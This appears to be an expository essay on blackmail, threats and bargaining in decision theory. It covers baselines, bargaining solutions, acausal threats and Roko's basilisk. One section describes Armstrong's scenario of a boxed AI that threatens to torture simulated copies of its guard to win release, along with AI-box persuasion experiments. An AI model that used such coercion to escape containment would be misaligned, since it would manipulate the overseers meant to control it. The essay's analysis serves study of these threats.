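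A target who can calculate whether paying or refusing is the better policy may not need to label the demand a threat or an offer. Suppose he values the child's life at $1,000,000, and a share s of the bystanders who charge payers would save the child for free if they knew he would refuse. Paying costs him $1,000, and refusing costs him (1 − s) × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if s is above 99.9%, so he should nearly always pay, whether or not the demand is extortion. This supports Nesov's suspicion that the verdict comes first and the label follows. He still needs a default, though, because s is an estimate of what bystanders would do if they could not get his money.

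### Baselines in the philosophy of coercion

Philosophers had met the same problem much earlier. Robert Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969, the same year he published Newcomb's problem. According to E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, his conditions for coercing someone into not doing something include threatening to respond if they do it, making the act substantially less attractive, and intending the threat to have this effect.

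These conditions depend on what a threat is. Nozick held that a threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the debate, gives an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they had reason to expect, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. By that standard, the bystander at the pond is making an offer, because the child would drown without her.

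Nozick's later baseline, which Zimmerman discusses in *Coercive Wage Offers*, depends only on people's prior rights. It resembles the test of what is owed, and has the same difficulty when the parties disagree about their rights. Even so, most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by comparing the victim's situation with some baseline, as Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

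The philosopher Hillel Steiner put the comparison into symbols. Let a be how good things are for the target if he accepts, b how good they are if he declines, and n how good they would have been with no proposal:

- offer: a > b = n
- threat: n > a > b
- "throffer", a mixture of the two: a > n > b

In the basic blackmail case, n is 0, a is −d and b is −h, so the proposal is a threat. A man makes a throffer if he offers a homeowner more than her house is worth to her and says he will burn it down if she declines. Stevens objects in *Coercive Offers* that a proposal can still be an offer when declining is better than accepting, as when someone offers too little for a house. Steiner's scheme is easy to repair on this point, but it also takes n as given, and the parties usually dispute n.

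### Armstrong's attempt to do without a default

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the case of the baron and the countess, wanted a decision theory that resists blackmail but can still negotiate. Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, tries to define blackmail by commitments alone. The blackmailer commits to doing X unless the target does Y, under two conditions:

- X is against her own interest, so she would not do it if she knew that the target would never do Y.
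- The target would prefer that she had not made the commitment.

Threatening to publish love letters unless the victim pays, when publication would embarrass both the victim and the blackmailer, fits this definition, but so does setting a firm price. Suppose a seller values a collector's item at £9 and commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. Rejecting £9.50 is against his interest, and the buyer would rather he had not committed. If he had bought the item for £500 and the buyer valued it at £1,000, his commitment would seem reasonable, though the formal structure would be the same. Armstrong could not find a formal difference between the letters and the sale.

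Richard Kennaway, a commenter, thought the difference was obvious. The buyer can decline and be where he was before, while the recipient of the threat is worse off whether he pays or refuses. Armstrong answered that this test again relies on a default, and people often dispute what the default is. He gave the example of a contract for a car at £100 that doesn't mention the colour. The buyer prefers black, and green paint costs the maker far more, so nobody thought to specify it. The maker then threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays more. Armstrong asked whether the status quo was a black car or just a car. Kennaway thought it was clearly a black car, because both sides had reasonably presumed one.

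Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, treated both cases as ways of dividing the gains from an agreement. If the item is worth £9 to the seller and £1,000 to the buyer, a sale creates £991 for them to share. Destroying the letters also creates a gain, because the baron and the countess would each lose 100 if they were published, making 200 in total. If he destroys them for nothing, each gains 100. If she pays him 10, he gains 110 and she gains 90. Destroying them for nothing is the natural settlement, so his demand is greedy, and refusing it amounts to insisting on a fair share.

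The commenter wedrifid concluded that we call something blackmail when we have decided to reject a split in an ultimatum game, such as Yudkowsky's take-it-or-leave-it division of $10. Nesov found this satisfactory because it explains both the refusal and the sense of unfairness. But the explanation works only if we already know which division is natural. An even split gives the right answer for the baron and the countess because they would lose the same amount from publication. If she would lose 100 and he would lose nothing, an even split of the gain would have her pay him 50.

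### Threat points

Bargaining theory has a formal place for what happens without an agreement. In the standard approach, as Esteban and Sakovics describe it, a bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the parties could agree on and a threat point, which is the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction if they do not agree. Nash's 1950 solution, which Kalai and Kalai (2011) set out, chooses the agreement that maximises

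(u₁ − t₁) × (u₂ − t₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' payoffs and t₁ and t₂ are their payoffs at the threat point. When the parties can pay each other and value money equally, this divides the gain evenly. The theory does not have to classify a proposal as a threat or an offer, because the same formula applies to both.

However, under the formula, people can gain by finding ways to do harm. Suppose a blackmailer can inflict a harm of $1,000 on the target at no cost to herself. If she does so when they fail to agree, the threat point is $0 for her and −$1,000 for him. For a payment of p, the product of their gains is p × ($1,000 − p), which is highest when p is $500, so he pays her $500 to leave him alone.

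This is the main complaint in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. It concerns the CoCo value, a related solution in which each side's threat is whatever maximises its own payoff minus the other's. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never leaves a player worse off. That assumption fails in Chicken, where a driver whose car came without a steering wheel does better than one who can steer.

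Diffractor first suggested using a threat point where each side responds as well as it can to the other, so that nobody plans a harm just to improve their bargaining position. But a game can have many such points, and the players may disagree about which to use. A commenter added that players would also have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining began, to move the threat point in their favour.

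### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value on the AI Alignment Forum. It specifies what each side should get, whereas safe Pareto improvements limit the damage of a clash without deciding who should yield. The ROSE value's main attraction is that giving players buttons that destroy each other's payoffs, at no loss to whoever presses them, doesn't change the result.

It is simplest when one side can act and the other can only pay. The payer finds out how much the other would get from her favourite action, then pays her just enough to choose whatever is best for the two of them together. Suppose the blackmailer has these options:

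| Her action | Her payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | $40 | $10 |
| Best for both together | $20 | $80 |
| Her favourite, plus a costless harm | $40 | −$990 |

The second action produces the most in total, $100, so every solution has her take it. What differs is the payment. Leaving aside the extra cent that would make her strictly prefer the deal, the results are:

| | Blackmailer gets | Target gets |
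|---|---|---|
| CoCo value, if the harm is not available | $65 | $35 |
| CoCo value, if the harm is available | $565 | −$465 |
| ROSE value, in either case | $40 | $60 |

The player's ability to do $1,000 of harm is worth $500 to her under the CoCo value, but nothing under the ROSE value, because she can get $40 without using it. By the same reasoning, the target owes the blackmailer nothing in the basic blackmail case, because carrying out the threat would only cost her money and her favourite action is therefore to do nothing.

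When both sides can act, ROSE ("Random-Order Surplus Extraction") considers each of them moving first, lets the first mover take as much of the gain as possible, and averages the results. Diffractor proved that no other solution meets a few plausible requirements in the one-sided case, but had no equally satisfying argument for the general case.

The value is less resistant to harms that depend on what the target does. If he has moves of his own, a first mover can sometimes make every reply bad for him except the one that suits her. Such a threat still works, but Diffractor notes that what he concedes is proportional to what she gains by it, not to how much it would hurt him. If it would improve her position by $10 and cost him $100, he gives up about $10.

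Honest sellers can also do badly under the formula. A commenter described a baker who has spent $1 on ingredients and can either hand over the loaf or throw it away. Since the loaf is worth nothing to him, the customer owes him only one cent. He would have got $1.01 if they had agreed on a price before he baked it. But if we model the sale as needing both sides' agreement, an object worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9. The payment therefore depends on who can decline, and someone has to decide that before applying the formula.

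The ROSE value also uses people's current preferences, so a blackmailer can still profit by changing hers. Suppose exposure would cost the target $1,000, and the blackmailer has taught herself to enjoy exposing people as much as receiving $900. Exposing him is now her favourite action, and he has to pay her $900 to prevent it. To avoid rewarding her, the calculation would have to use the preferences she had before she saw that she could profit by changing them.

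## Threats between agents who never communicate

In the cases so far, the target hears from his blackmailer or at least knows that she is studying him. An acausal threat is a form of predicted blackmail in which nobody sends a letter, so the target learns of the threat only by working out what some other agent would do. That agent may not exist yet, or may live in a part of the universe that no signal from Earth can reach.

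The target of a blackmail letter learns from it that a blackmailer exists, has decided to threaten him, and has a particular demand. Without a letter, he would have to work all of this out himself. He could also choose not to do that reasoning, an option the recipient of a letter doesn't have.

### Acausal trade

Acausal threats are the hostile version of an older idea, acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines this as a trade in which two agents who may have no contact each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch imagines one civilisation that values animal welfare and another that values beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives, each expecting the other to do its part. Either could skip its part, but a partner who predicts well would foresee this and do nothing in return.

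CDT rules out such trades because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Armstrong adds in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that cooperating with a follower of CDT in this situation would be foolish, since the follower would not cooperate in return. Two followers of EDT could cooperate if each thought they would probably reach the same decision.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes cooperating with distant civilisations on the basis of correlation. If I cooperate, I learn that agents who reason as I do probably cooperate too. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a set of answers to objections, distinguishes this from trade, which relies on reciprocity, where each side acts on condition that the other does. Threats also need reciprocity, because the blackmailer has to treat people who pay differently from people who refuse.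 Someone can therefore accept that similar agents cooperate at a distance and still doubt that they can threaten each other.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat comes from a July 2010 post by a LessWrong user called Roko. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko started from timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Suppose the target knows the exact source code of an agent that will exist after him. The agent is programmed to reward him if he leaves it a large sum of money and to do something he dislikes if he doesn't. If he is certain that the agent will exist, knowing its code seems to force him to pay, although nobody has sent him a demand.

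Roko applied this to a future AI built to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI could do more good the sooner it existed, so it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be in the most danger, because they were best placed to simulate the AI. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Readers later named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people at risk.

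Yudkowsky replied angrily to the post. He wrote that distant blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. He deleted the post, which mentioned someone who had terrible nightmares about the idea, and banned the subject from the forum for several years.

Outsiders took the ban as a sign that the forum's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes much of this impression to the ban, since it prevented users from explaining what they thought. Most people who commented in 2010 rejected the argument, usually because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing anyone. Roko wrote the post as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans for AI, though some critics supposed he wanted to promote them.

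Yudkowsky later called his outburst foolish. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right, but he had feared that some variant might work, and he did not think anyone would benefit from reading about it. His comment from 2010 is broadly consistent with this, although in it he also said that Roko had potentially given superintelligent machines a stronger motive for blackmail. Someone who read only that comment could easily have thought that he accepted more of the argument than he did.

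### What such a threat requires

An acausal threat has to meet four conditions:

- The target models the blackmailer well enough for his expectations to depend on what she would really do.
- The blackmailer knows or can predict how the target responds.
- She punishes people who refuse and spares people who pay.
- She still has a reason to punish when it is too late for punishment to change anything.

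*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an ordinary threat in which a blackmailer demands $1,000. She has a button that destroys the target's $10,000 but costs her $500 to press. The threat becomes acausal if she comes into existence only after the target has decided whether to set aside $1,000 for her, and then finds out what he did.

This reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem. The target is now the predictor. He forecasts whether the threatener would press the button and acts on that forecast before she chooses. She has no reason to be someone who punishes unless this makes him more likely to expect punishment.

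Suppose he pays whenever he expects punishment, and his forecast is right with probability a, whichever kind of agent she is. On average she gets:

- if she would punish: a × $1,000 − (1 − a) × $500
- if she would not punish: (1 − a) × $1,000

She gets more as someone who punishes only when a, the accuracy of his forecasts, is above 60%. If his forecasts are 52% accurate, she gets $280 as someone who punishes and $480 as someone who doesn't, so she is better off not punishing and collecting from people who mistakenly fear that she will.

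Yudkowsky made much the same point in a 2014 Reddit statement, reproduced on LessWrong. A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed its threat and it used no resources to carry it out. To rule this out, the target would need to know the AI very well, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to blackmail even if they tried.

The cost of punishment may be a weak obstacle, however. In general, the target's accuracy has to exceed (c + d)/(c + 2d), where c is what punishing costs the blackmailer and d is the demand. If pressing the button costs her $1 instead of $500, an accuracy of 50.03% is enough. A powerful AI might need very few resources to punish people, relative to the value of what it wanted from them. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 set of answers by a LessWrong moderator, asked why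 the AI would not torture people if doing so raised the chance of cooperation even slightly.

An AI's willingness to punish may not make human targets any more likely to comply. Someone whose picture of a future AI comes from a forum post would be equally afraid whatever the AI turned out to be like. Its willingness to punish has no effect on his forecast, so punishing him would use resources, however few, for no gain. Similarly, a target doesn't have to refuse a blackmailer who picks victims by age and income, because that choice doesn't depend on whether the target would refuse. The AI has a reason to punish only if the target's forecast depends on the AI's decision.

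Even a target who could make a good forecast has little reason to make one. A commenter on a related threat asked why anyone would bother to verify a blackmailer's commitment when they would be better off if she could not commit. Another replied that the blackmailer might also have committed to punishing people who refused to check. But the target would have to learn of that second commitment, and he could decline to investigate it too.

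### How the theories respond

The four theories differ on whether they permit a blackmailer to carry out an acausal threat and on how a target should treat one.

| | A blackmailer who knows that the target refused | A target who has received no message |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | does not punish | ignores any agent his act cannot affect |
| EDT | does not punish | refuses, unless he has already convinced himself that someone is threatening him |
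| FDT and UDT | may punish, if the target could have foreseen it | refuses, if being a refuser makes punishment unlikely enough |

A blackmailer who follows CDT keeps her $500, because the target has already made his decision. A target who follows CDT gives no weight to a threat from an agent in a distant part of the universe, because nothing he does can affect her. But if a future AI will read records of his behaviour, his refusal could cause it to punish him, and CDT counts this like any other effect. He can ignore that threat only because he expects the AI not to carry it out.

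EDT gives a blackmailer no reason to punish someone she knows has refused, just as it gives an agent no reason to leave the $1,000 after seeing that the other box is full. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the same difficulty for cooperation. If distant superintelligences already know everything we do, they would see our actions as fixed and beyond their influence. Agents who choose policies without updating on what they know might avoid the problem.

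EDT protects a target better before he has reasoned about the blackmailer in detail. At that point, as in Retro Blackmail, deciding to refuse is good news about what the blackmailer has predicted. If the target then convinces himself that a particular blackmailer has committed to punishing him, he is in the same position as someone who has received a blackmail letter, and EDT recommends giving in. Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail is therefore sound for a target who follows EDT. A target who follows UDT doesn't need this advice, because he keeps to the policy that looked best before he started thinking.

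FDT and UDT make acausal threats possible because they allow a blackmailer to punish a target in order to have been predictable. They also provide the usual argument for refusing to pay. If a target would refuse no matter what he expected, punishing him costs the blackmailer $500 and gains her nothing. A target who would pay loses $1,000 to any agent who can make herself predictable enough.

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky called it obvious that agents should make all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but admitted that nobody could yet prove this. According to LessWrong, nobody has shown that agents following theories such as FDT and UDT give in to blackmail, and nobody has defined an equilibrium without blackmail. Applying the rule also requires telling a trade from a threat. That depends on what the other agent would do by default, which is harder to identify when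 the target has never met it.

### When refusing might not help

A blackmailer could commit to punishing everyone who does not pay, without first considering how anyone would respond. Refusing does not deter her, just as it does not deter a blackmailer who has already won a commitment race. A letter would at least show the target that the blackmailer exists. Without one, he has to estimate the chance that she does.

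With the figures above, paying costs $1,000 and punishment costs $10,000, so he should pay only if refusing raises the chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points compared with paying. If each of the four conditions has a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 6.25%, so he should refuse.

Threats of torture are harder to dismiss in this way. If the harm is a million times as bad as meeting the demand, a difference of more than one in a million in the probability of harm is enough to justify complying. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is a good reason to believe in God, and is open to the same objection. The target can imagine an agent who punishes people for helping a future AI as easily as one who punishes them for refusing. A letter comes from one blackmailer with one demand,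 so the target knows which choice risks punishment. Without a letter, it is unclear whether complying makes punishment less likely.

A refuser could also be punished because other people pay. Suppose that everyone forecasts the blackmailer perfectly and a share f of them pay when they expect punishment. Punishing everyone who doesn't pay earns her an average of f × $1,000 − (1 − f) × $500 per person, which is positive when f is above one-third. If forecasts are only 80% accurate, f must be above one-half for this policy to earn her more than never punishing.

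The blackmailer could save money by sparing the people she knows would never have paid. But if they go free, people who now pay have a reason to stop, so she may prefer to punish everyone who doesn't pay. In 2010 Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever people had done under the influence of real acausal blackmail, so that blackmailers would gain nothing from those who gave in.

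The argument for refusing also assumes that the target reasons as FDT or UDT prescribes. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out that understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from implementing it. This should reassure people who fear that reading about FDT has made them vulnerable to blackmail. It is less reassuring for people who rely on their decision to refuse, since they may still give in out of fear. Their main protection is that their fear does not depend on what any real blackmailer would do.

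### Threats against simulated copies

Stuart Armstrong described a different kind of threat in *The AI in a box boxes you* in February 2010. In his scenario, an AI confined to a computer can communicate only by text with a guard who can release it. People usually worried that such an AI would simply persuade the guard to let it out. LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* describes experiments on this, including five in which Yudkowsky played the AI and the guard had to listen for at least two hours.

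Armstrong's AI threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of its guard and torture each for a thousand subjective years if he does not let it out of its box. It adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, experience everything he has experienced since, and be tortured only if they too refuse to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

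The AI delivers this threat in words, so it is not acausal in the earlier sense. It works by making the guard doubt that he is the original. If he believes that a million copies of him exist and that he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, he should put his chance of being the original at one in 1,000,001. If he is a copy, refusing will get him tortured, and agreeing won't release the AI, because a copy has no control over the real computer.

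CDT therefore recommends that a selfish guard open the box, unless release would be more than a million times as bad for him as the torture. This makes CDT very vulnerable to the threat, even though it gives no weight to a blackmailer in another part of the universe. In Neal's argument about simulated choosers in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking only one box because of the same doubt about whether the chooser is a simulation. In Armstrong's case, however, a selfish copy has his own torture to fear.

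The philosopher Adam Elga had reached a similar conclusion in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and so should surrender.

Yudkowsky answered Armstrong with the argument for refusing ordinary blackmail. He said he always presses the reset button in such situations, so an AI able to simulate him would have no reason to make the threat. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could instead simulate people who are very like the guard but do not press the button. The guard is then less likely to be one of the copies, but the AI can still threaten people he may care about.

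Several commenters doubted that a confined AI could carry out the threat, because it would have to reconstruct a person's mind from a text conversation and then run millions of copies on limited hardware. Another objection was that the AI would gain nothing by torturing copies after the guard had refused. These objections are strong if the guard is the original, but a copy could find them just as convincing, because the AI controls everything a copy remembers about the computer and its limits.

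One commenter proposed a defence that uses the same doubt. The guard commits to having a future friendly AI simulate his situation many times and reward every copy who refuses. If the friendly AI makes 99 copies for each one the boxed AI could make, someone who hears the threat has at most a 1% chance of being a copy who faces torture. The commenter noted that this would not help a guard who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness. It also requires the guard to be confident that he or his successors will keep the commitment.

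### How likely acausal threats are

Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as far as he knew, Roko's basilisk does not work and nobody had been "bitten" by it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats do not work on humans, because making a specific, conditional deal with an AI by simulating it would take an enormous brain, and vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough. The moderator who wrote it knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion. It recommends sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist over further study for anyone distressed by the subject, since thinking harder would be either pointless or harmful.

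One commenter objected that no direct argument settles the question, so the case for moving on must be that further thought is unproductive. In *Is acausal extortion possible*, a sceptic told a worried questioner that there are severe "epistemic barriers", since we do not know that other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. The questioner replied that they found it fairly convincing that all possible worlds are real. But those worlds would also include agents who punish people for giving in, so accepting that they are real doesn't tell anyone whether to give in.

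Critch doubts that simulation would matter much even to agents who could afford it. If each agent simulates the other, each simulation has to contain another, and so on without end. *Acausal normalcy* proposes that they would rely on proofs about each other, using a result called Payor's lemma. Write □x for "x is provable". The lemma states that if □(□x → x) provably implies x, then x is provable. The proof is short:

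1. By ordinary logic, x implies (□x → x).
2. So □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Combined with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. Since we have now proved □x → x, we also have □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, x.

Let x be "we both keep the agreement", and suppose each agent keeps it whenever □(□x → x) holds. Then the lemma's assumption is true, so both keep the agreement without simulating each other.

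This weakens the argument that acausal dealings need a vast brain, though an agent would still need to know how the other one reasons. It helps a blackmailer less, because the proof works only when both agents have adopted a rule that makes them cooperate under the right condition. A target who refuses no matter what he can prove has no such rule, so the blackmailer's proof can't rely on one.

Critch also expects many civilisations to take part, and so to deal with one another more through shared norms than through separate bargains. They could refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose embargoes. If enough of them refused to deal with blackmailers, threats would become less profitable, but this depends on what distant civilisations want, and there is no evidence about that.

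The idea that such threats work on people still has defenders. A LessWrong post from 26 April 2026, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, has a score of −8 in a list of links under the 2023 answers. Forum votes are only a rough guide to opinion, since the 2023 answers also scored so low that their author asked readers what was wrong with them.

Acausal threats are a more serious concern once advanced AI exists. A commenter under the 2023 answers agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but was "pretty worried" about this later period, when the argument for this no longer applies. Two AIs might inspect each other's code, or reason accurately about code they had never seen. The first two conditions for an acausal threat could then hold, and whether a threat was worth making would depend on which AI had adapted its policy to the other's.
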